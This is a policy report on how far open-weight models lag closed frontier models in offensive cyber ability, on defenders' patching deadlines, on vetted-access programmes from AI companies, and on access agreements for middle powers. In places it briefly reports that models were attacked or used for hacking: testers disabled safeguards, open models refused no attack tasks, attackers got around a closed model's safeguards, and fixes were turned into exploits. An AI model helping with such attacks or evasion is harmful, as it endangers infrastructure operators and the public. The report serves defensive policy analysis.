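*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. Some of the tasks suit a data analyst, and others need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than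 tasks, and because a model that stalls partway through an attack may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

Other groups got similar results. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. Epoch AI had found a smaller gap in general ability, averaging four months since January.

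The gap also depends on the task. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 per cent, so the test may no longer distinguish between the leading models. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test of the same skill, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. If these results are right, defenders could get much of the benefit of Mythos 5 from an open model before attackers could use one to write exploits as good as Mythos 5's.

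### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot AI published its weights. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each flaw, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores Kimi K3 at 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) puts the average for the top American models at 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

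The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven of ten.

A 10 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The attempts would also be cheap, since AISI estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real security team might notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out.

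The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the tests compared the models' skill, not what a criminal could get from each one as sold. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal might therefore have found it more useful than a stronger American model that refused to help. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. But the security firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified solutions on the hardest set of challenges.

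Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the British institute's new simulated networks. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

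Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. But anyone with the hardware could now run a model roughly as good at these attacks as the one the US government had barred foreigners from using in June. Removing hacking data either made little difference or kept the model from being even better. Developers may struggle to remove hacking ability without damaging a model's general skill with code.

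If Moonshot kept to its date, the catch-up time for Mythos 5 was 148 days. Uren's case against restricting Mythos 5 was therefore premature in June but much stronger by November. By then OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which could complete Zero Energy, the institute's hardest test. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

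### The defender's deadline

A defender who wants to use a closed model to fix a flaw before attackers can find it with a comparable open one has to meet this condition:

access delay + repair time < catch-up time

The access delay is the time between the model's release and the day the defender receives it. Repair time runs from that day until the defender has found the flaw, checked it, written a patch and installed it.

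Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access, so the delay was at most 93 days. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months (183 to 213 days) would leave at least 90 to 120 days for repairs. The 148 days that Kimi K3.1 Pro took would leave at least 55.

The table compares ENISA with the American organisations on the Commerce Department's list. Those organisations had access to Mythos 5 by 30 June, 21 days after its release.

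| Catch-up time | Basis | Days left for ENISA | Days left for listed US organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | AISI's lower estimate, July | 29 | 101 |
| 148 days | Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 127 |
| 183 days | Epoch AI's lower estimate | 90 | 162 |
| 213 days | Epoch AI's upper estimate | 120 | 192 |

Suppose finding and checking a flaw takes 30 days and writing the patch takes another 14. If attackers catch up in 148 days, a European organisation that got the model when ENISA did would have 11 days left to install the patch, and a listed American one would have 83. If attackers catch up in 122 days, the European organisation's patch would be finished 15 days after attackers had caught up. A treatment plant that has to plan its outages weeks ahead could miss an 11-day deadline but would probably meet an 83-day one.

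These figures are generous to European operators, since a power company that was still waiting for the model in September had even less time.

ENISA waited much less time for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced the model at the start of September, and ENISA was testing it by the 11th, according to BDM, when almost all of the catch-up time remained. A company or government can shorten an access delay by deciding to, whereas faster repairs require more staff and more frequent outages.

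### Weaknesses of the calculation

The condition applies to flaws that attackers still have to discover. Attackers can identify a flaw from a published fix without the best model. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An operator that installs a public patch two months late could therefore be attacked with an older open model, even if the operator meets the deadline in the table.

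Test scores are also an imperfect measure of what attackers can do. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks make the gap between open and closed models look almost half its true size. If that were true of Epoch AI's cyber index, the catch-up time would be about a year and ENISA would have had at least nine months. But the post is about AI capabilities more broadly, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in under five months on networks that AISI built itself. AISI does think its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try every way of improving their performance.

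More computing power can also raise a model's score. Lyptus measured models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. An attacker who uses more computing power on an open model might catch up sooner than tests with a fixed token limit would indicate.

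Some attackers do not have to wait for an open model. They can steal a login to a closed model or get around its safeguards, as the Chinese group did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Hostile states may also have private models. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese government has better models that no company has announced. The estimates of the delay apply best to criminals and to states without their own AI developers, and are closer to an upper limit for China.

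Other attackers will take longer, because an open model is of little use to them without the hardware to run it and people who know how to use it.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

How far open models trail in ability depends on both the gap in months and how fast the best models improve. Lyptus found that the length of the tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which is also its estimate of the gap. Open models could therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If task length doubled every 9.8 months, the average since 2019, the same gap would mean open models could complete tasks about two-thirds as long.

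Winter-Levy sets out four scenarios for middle powers, based on the speed of progress and the size of the gap (the "frontier premium"). A different access policy suits each one.

Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World". One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, American chips keep the United States ahead, and its security agencies restrict the best models to a small group. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers to secure a place in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. To protect infrastructure, they would also need guaranteed access for their most important defenders, preferably agreed before the gap becomes large, while they have more bargaining power.

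In "Tiered Access", the gap is large but progress is slow. Late access is less harmful because attackers also have to wait longer, which leaves time to vet organisations and hear appeals. Published rules that give different defenders different levels of access work best in this setting.

In "Transform or Die", progress is fast and the gap is small. Attackers soon get whatever defenders have, so a long approval process would use up most of the defenders' advantage. Governments would do better to give manufacturers and national cyber agencies access on the day of release and spend heavily on repairs. Special access matters least in "Adopt for Advantage", where progress is slow and the gap is small. A country can buy or download a good model and concentrate on helping hospitals and utilities use it.

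The cyber results of 2026 fall between "Transform or Die" and "Chokepoint World". Progress was fast and open models were only a few months behind, but the Zero Energy results showed that a few months could make a large difference. Open models' progress on that test will help show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. If no open model can complete it by early April 2027, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the catch-up time will have grown beyond the institute's range, and countries without guaranteed access will have more reason to worry.

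## Company programmes for vetted defenders

A defender who wants a closed model's full cyber abilities before attackers catch up has to apply to the company that makes it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run programmes that give vetted organisations more access than the public can buy. These programmes are the main working examples of differential access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that they have made AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity.

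### Matching models to defenders

The most detailed proposal for differential access dates from 2025, before Project Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak existed. It sets out three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

Promote Access suits models that would add little to an attacker's abilities. The developer sells them to anyone or publishes the weights, and encourages defenders to use them, for example with discounts. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its customers are and varies what the model will do for each. The maker of an operating system might get a model with almost no safeguards. A small security firm might get one that will demonstrate a flaw but won't plan a whole attack, and the public would get one with the usual safeguards.

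Deny by Default is for models that could give a criminal gang the skills of a state intelligence service. Only a few defenders can use such a model, under constant monitoring, but the developer should still find some way to help other defenders.

To choose an approach, the developer rates the model on a scale from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). It rates several kinds of work separately and uses the highest score. It also has to allow for improvements that users could make by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to better tools.

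The developer then considers each defender's maturity, meaning its ability to use the model well and keep it secure, and its importance to other people. A large software supplier scores highly on both. A rural hospital is important but has few security staff, so the design would reach it through its security suppliers or a testing service. In a testing service, a government or developer would keep the model, use it to attack the hospital's network with permission, and give the hospital the findings.

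The technical safeguards are identity checks, limits on what each user can get the model to do, and logs that help the developer spot misuse. The developer should decide what it wants to protect before it picks defenders, and revise the access tiers as models improve.

Companies now apply different approaches to the same model. Like their predecessors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This lets far more people use the model, but it depends on the safeguards being effective.

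### Anthropic: from Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's first members itself. Besides giving them free credits, it promised $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. It also promised to share what it learned. In June Anthropic reported that members were exchanging information and good practice, but neither announcement requires members to share the flaws they find.

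In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its scanning tool, Claude Security, so that business customers could get the model's findings without using it directly. A person has to approve every patch. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch has much less opportunity to do so.

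On 6 October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its less restricted models. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |
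| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every new applicant with the US government.

Applicants for Defense Access must confirm that staff use a second proof of identity at login. They must also replace their API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they must use a login method that resists phishing and stop using long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

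Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and the programme normally requires people to review what its automated checks flag. Anthropic is developing a way for customers to keep the data on their own cloud systems.

### OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TechInformed reported that OpenAI also published a plan in April under which users would accept more checks and monitoring in return for more capable models. The plan rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a small closed group.

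The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised test attacks and research into flaws, and only organisations can apply for it.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests from organisations in the Blue tier, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation is in the Red tier. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a separate approval. A Blue member therefore gets less help with security work from OpenAI's newest models than a Defense Access member gets from Anthropic's.

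OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the route from application to supervised use. An administrator submits a form, and Persona, an identity-checking firm that Anthropic also uses, verifies the business. OpenAI then decides which tier, users and models to approve. The administrator must then switch on access for those users. OpenAI advises starting with a narrow task and naming in advance who will run it and who will review the results.

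Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone does not qualify.

US public bodies have an easier route. Under an agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency, OpenAI approves every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body for Blue at half the commercial price. The term runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The same bodies can request Red, but at full price.

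### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched an equivalent programme in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, from Google, describes the members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also includes healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the priorities.

Fairwind gives its members early access to models. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected defenders, without its usual guardrails. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google limited its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to vetted defenders on 29 October and had opened it to paying developers and businesses by 10 November.

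The twelve-day head start is shorter than the two weeks that open-source maintainers took, on average, to patch a serious flaw reported by Anthropic. This matters less if the public version refuses dangerous requests. Google also has a version with stronger security skills, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. The company is offering Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to it, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

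### Who can afford the models and use them

The strongest models have become cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. A search that reads 200 million tokens and writes 20 million costs $2,400. A utility could run one every month for $28,800 a year, probably less than it would pay an engineer to deal with the results.

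On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets, starting in the United States. It aims for them to use the money within six months, by about early March 2027. It is giving priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives two different descriptions of what the $1 billion covers. One lists access, training, technical support and partnerships, and the other lists only subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. If so, providing it may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, and a waterworks could not use it to buy a new controller.

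Even a billion dollars is not much when divided among small operators. If all of it went to the nearly 49,500 community water systems in the United States, each would get about $20,000, enough for eight searches like the one above at Anthropic's prices. A deadline for using the credits also encourages operators to look for flaws even if they have no one to fix them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee applicants funding or a timetable.

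The training may help small operators more than the credits do. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local bodies. The pilot gives an initial group of public bodies and water systems hands-on help with ranking and repairing flaws. After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in credits. It says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but it did not say in its announcement how many utilities were helped or how many flaws were fixed.

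Operators that cannot run a model themselves may be able to use one through a supplier. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. TechInformed points out that this moves some responsibility for oversight to suppliers, which attackers already target. It cites a report by the security firm Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools made up 26 per cent of detections. An intruder who took over one supplier could reach many of the waterworks it serves.

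OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks. On 23 September it announced that it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026).

In November OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described its work with NATO's communications agency, which gives the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cyber models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, almost 1,400 times as many as the search priced above used. According to NewsX, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its cyber features in May, when a Commission spokesperson said Anthropic had been less forthcoming. None of these offers gives a European utility its own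 account.

### A European water utility applies

Suppose a city-owned utility in an EU country supplies 300,000 people, has three security staff, and hires an outside firm to test its network once a year. The manufacturer of its pump controllers keeps the source code. The utility wants to investigate alerts, check its network settings, and learn whether an intruder could reach the pumps. The table shows how the utility would probably fare under the published rules.

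| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving who it is | Passes with its registration details and an official's identity document | Passes, once it works out whether to use the enterprise or government form |
| Access for everyday defence | Probably passes: Defense Access is meant for infrastructure operators | Probably passes for Blue, with no published deadline for a decision |
| Security and data rules | Stalls if its logins don't meet the December standard or its lawyers reject 30-day retention | Passes for Blue; would need single sign-on for Red |
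| Test attack on the pumps | Fails on its own; its testing firm would have to apply | Fails or stalls: needs separate approval for Red |
| Financial help | No general subsidy for utilities | Does not qualify for the US government discount; can register interest in credits |

Defense Access would cover the first two jobs. Anthropic's terms set no nationality requirement for that tier, so the utility could have Mythos 5.2 within days. But it could not search the controllers' source code and would have to rely on the manufacturer to do so.

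The test attack is harder to arrange. An in-house team would need evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates, to get Red Team Access, but the utility has no such team. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The firm would need separate approval to work for customers.

It is also unclear which tier the firm would need. Anthropic's table puts test attacks on critical infrastructure under Specialized Access, but elsewhere the terms describe that tier as for "systemically important" infrastructure, which may not include a utility of this size. If the firm did need Specialized Access, the US government would help decide whether the firm could use the model to test a European city's pumps.

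An otherwise identical city-owned utility would have an advantage if it were in Ohio. If OpenAI recognised it as a government body, it would get automatic approval for Blue at half price until the end of 2028. It could also apply for credits from a scheme that gives priority to American water systems.

### How well the programmes work

Most claims about how well these models perform come from the companies selling them. For example, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's figure of 88.2 per cent for Carbon on SEC-bench Pro, a security test. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent, but according to a footnote, each company's score is based on different tasks, so a utility cannot use them to choose between the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several of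 the models independently, but its simulated attacks do not measure how much a programme helps its members.

Access has improved most in speed. ENISA waited up to 93 days after Mythos 5's release to get access, while Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. An approved organisation can also use later models without reapplying, so it could get the next one with almost no delay. Applicants for Specialized Access have no such assurance.

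The programmes still reach only a small share of those who need them. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, while Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI says Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both check users of these programmes much more thoroughly than ordinary customers, and seat limits and short-lived keys reduce the damage from a stolen login. But the companies cannot learn from an identity check what a genuine employee of a real company intends to do. The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again.

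The companies also disagree about which customers are risky. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. A national cyber agency that belongs to an intelligence service might therefore find OpenAI's programme easier to join.

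Anthropic is the most open about its criteria. It tells applicants what evidence to prepare and lists reasons for refusal, which partly answers the complaint that nobody knew how it chose Glasswing's members. Some of these reasons are hard for applicants to assess, such as the risk that someone could force them to hand over their access. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI lists broader factors, including how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That factor favours a software maker over a utility that mainly protects itself. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind the result. Google had published neither prices nor selection criteria for an earlier restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*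 (2026).

Continuity of access is the weakest point of all three programmes for anyone outside the United States. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company promises in its terms to give foreign members notice or a replacement model if the US government intervenes. Joining both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes would protect a European utility against one company's mistake or refusal, but not against a US government order that covered both.

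## Agreements and public bodies that could share access

Anthropic or OpenAI can approve a European power company to use its best model, but neither can promise that the US government will let that access continue. An agreement with the US government might make access more certain. Governments, think tanks and academics have proposed several kinds of agreement, which differ in who decides on access, who qualifies for it, what it includes and what an applicant can do about a refusal.

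### Published rules, notice and exemptions

Woodward and Rogoyski would let the producer state decide whether to restrict a model, but would require it to follow a procedure. The US government would publish its criteria, consult allies before acting, exempt allied defenders, and offer a remedy to those who lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the assurances countries seek about energy and defence supplies.

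The exemption would let national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries keep access to a model while the government restricted other users. Had such rules applied in June 2026, the Commerce Department might have warned allied cyber agencies about the fault in Fable 5, and Anthropic might have withdrawn that model from the public. A French grid operator on the exempt list could have kept using Mythos 5.

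An exemption works only if someone has vetted and listed the operators beforehand, because in June Anthropic could not even check its users' nationality in real time. The companies now do much of this checking through their programmes for vetted defenders.

A government may not have time to consult if attackers are already using a fault. It could promise months of notice before a policy change, but only a same-day warning in an emergency. It would have to define "emergency" narrowly so that it couldn't use the exception for every restriction.

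The remedy is the least developed part of the proposal. A foreign utility that sued in an American court would be challenging a national security decision, and judges usually defer to the government on those. Woodward and Rogoyski also want contracts to provide for notice and a transition period. They want buyers to get enforceable guarantees of continuity when the United States sells chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. But a company's guarantee gives the buyer little protection if the contract excuses the company for obeying a government order.

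### Country tiers

A government can also sort countries in advance, as the Biden administration did when it divided them into three groups in its AI diffusion framework of January 2025. The framework was the first to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, through a new category for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Tiers are quick to apply because most cases depend only on the customer's country. They are a crude guide to risk, since a careless bank in a favoured country gets better treatment than a careful one elsewhere. The framework also covered only exports of chips and weights, so even customers in the top tier gained no right to use a model on an American company's servers.

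At the G7 summit in June 2026, governments discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners' access. Diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) said the exemption would cover a limited number of partners, which could be countries or companies. Delegates raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner.

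Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The leaders were still discussing it on the last day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In the G7 (2026) statement, they instead tasked finance ministers and central bank governors with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

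Two weeks later the Commerce Department withdrew the ban, so the partners no longer needed an exemption. A trusted-partner list would still be useful if Washington imposed another ban, but the leaders did not say who would be on it.

### An independent body

Some critics want an independent regulator, rather than developers or export officials, to decide who gets access. Elected representatives would appoint its members, and no developer would write its criteria. A testing institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute would have a legal right to examine the most advanced models. It could refer a dangerous model to the regulator, which could delay the model's public release until defences had caught up. An organisation refused access could appeal to a court.

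This would be the fairest arrangement, but it is unclear which country's law would create it. Britain could set up such a body and give its institute the right to see unreleased models, a right it now lacks. That body could keep a model off the British market but could not make Anthropic supply one against American orders. An American regulator could bind the developers but would answer to American voters. An international regulator would need the consent of the United States, which would have to give up some of its control.

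The regulator would also need to leave routine cases to others. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 100,000 applied, and 50 examiners each decided two cases a day for 220 days a year, the regulator would take about four and a half years to decide them all. It would do better to write the criteria, check how the companies apply them, and hear appeals.

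### One agency for many countries

A regional agency could use a model on behalf of its member states, as ENISA might for the EU's 27 members. The developer, and in practice the US government, would decide whether the agency got the model. The agency would then choose which software and networks to search and send the results to the people who could fix them. A small country would get the same expertise as a large one, without having to negotiate its own access or hire its own specialists.

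Giving access to one shared agency instead of 27 national ones could reduce the risk of a leak. If each national agency had an independent one per cent chance per year of losing control of its login, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 24 per cent, compared with one per cent for a single agency. But if the shared agency kept its findings in one place, an intruder could steal a list of weaknesses from all 27 countries.

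A single agency could not search many networks either. Ten teams that each spent two weeks with every operator they visited could reach 260 operators a year, or about ten per member state. The agency would protect more people by searching software that many operators use, such as the code in a common brand of controller. Some governments might also refuse to let outsiders search their most sensitive systems.

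Getting access can be slow even for a single well-known agency such as ENISA. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that in June, after Anthropic had offered ENISA a model, the two still had to agree on how to keep that access secure on the European side. ENISA now has Mythos 5 only to evaluate it, and would need different terms and many more staff to use it for the member states' defence.

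### Bargaining together

Middle powers can each seek a deal with the United States or China, or they can coordinate with one another, as Chatham House recommends.

The EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others belong to a network that shares information about AI risks, and the United States is nominally a member. Chatham House wants the network to share warnings of attacks and support cross-border rapid-response teams. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host private channels between governments for use in a crisis. A shared response team would have helped even without a frontier model in 2017, when a malicious program disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it.

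Countries that negotiate as a bloc could also ask AI companies for better terms by appealing to the companies' need for customers' trust and stable computer systems. The bloc's members would decide what to ask for, and only they would benefit. Their main difficulty would be staying together, because Washington could offer one of them a better deal. Australia's allies in such a bloc might wonder what Australia would do if the United States offered it priority access.

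Governments have found it easier to cooperate on testing. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information about frontier models, coordinating evaluations, and exploring staff exchanges, but none of these measures gives a Canadian hospital access to a model.

The German Marshall Fund wants the United States inside the group, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they do more damage. The working group would build on a promise in the US-EU trade framework to seek an agreement on recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. At the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a broader, American-led coalition with binding safety rules, structured access to advanced models, and chip controls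 that exclude adversaries. OpenAI's Sam Altman said an "international forum" was needed, according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*.

Such a forum would at least have given Europeans a place to complain in June. But it would give them little added protection if the United States led it and could overrule the other members.

### What EU law already allows

The EU has more legal power over AI developers than most dependent states. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information and documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to reduce serious risks, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the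 EU market, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Commission has these powers to check whether a model is safe. It can't use them to search a Portuguese utility's network for flaws or to order a developer to supply that utility with a model. Its strongest sanction would take a model away from European defenders. Euronews reports that technology companies also dispute whether the rules apply before a model goes on the market.

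The Commission therefore has to ask for favours from companies it may investigate. A developer might worry that anything ENISA learns about its model will reach the Commission's AI Office and lead to a fine. The Commission might hesitate to punish a company whose model ENISA needs. Euronews reports that leading developers have preferred to work with Britain's institute because it has no regulatory power.

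The EU could reduce the conflict by barring ENISA from passing on what it learns during defensive work, except for evidence of serious danger. The exception would probably make developers less willing to cooperate, but a public agency could hardly keep such evidence to itself.

### The Commission's July plan

The European Commission published an action plan on 7 July that contains nine measures and no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. In the plan, the Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models.

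The European Commission plans a European Blueprint for structured access, due in the last quarter of 2026. The Blueprint will set out criteria for giving EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers access to models. It will also include security requirements, a simpler route to access for eligible organisations, and a way for developers to give early notice of their programmes. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law already defines 18 critical sectors, which gives the Commission a starting point for identifying the operators that matter.

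The Blueprint will be guidance, so developers can ignore it. The plan gives European operators no way to appeal if a developer denies them access. The Commission intends to prepare in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. It will also consider buying access jointly with member states, which might get them a lower price and a contract with a notice period.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre are due to set up a secure testing platform in the same quarter. Operators could use it to see how a model behaves on a simulated power or water network before using it on a real one. But participants must pay their own costs and arrange their own access to a model, so a utility that no developer has approved would have no model to test.

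The Commission also wants the EU to be able to evaluate models itself by 2027, because most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. This would give it better information about models' dangers, but it would still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Some of the plan's measures for repairing software could help defenders sooner, because they don't need Washington's permission. In one pilot, governments, infrastructure operators and manufacturers would lend skilled people or AI tools to the maintainers of important open-source software. The Commission also plans a competition to develop an AI system that helps security teams fix flaws. These measures address the shortage of people to check and repair software, which more access to Mythos 5 would do little to relieve.

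### Whether allies can trust a promise

A new US administration can quickly rescind published rules, as one did with the diffusion framework after four months. Guarantees that Congress wrote into law would be harder to reverse, but a later Congress could still repeal them.

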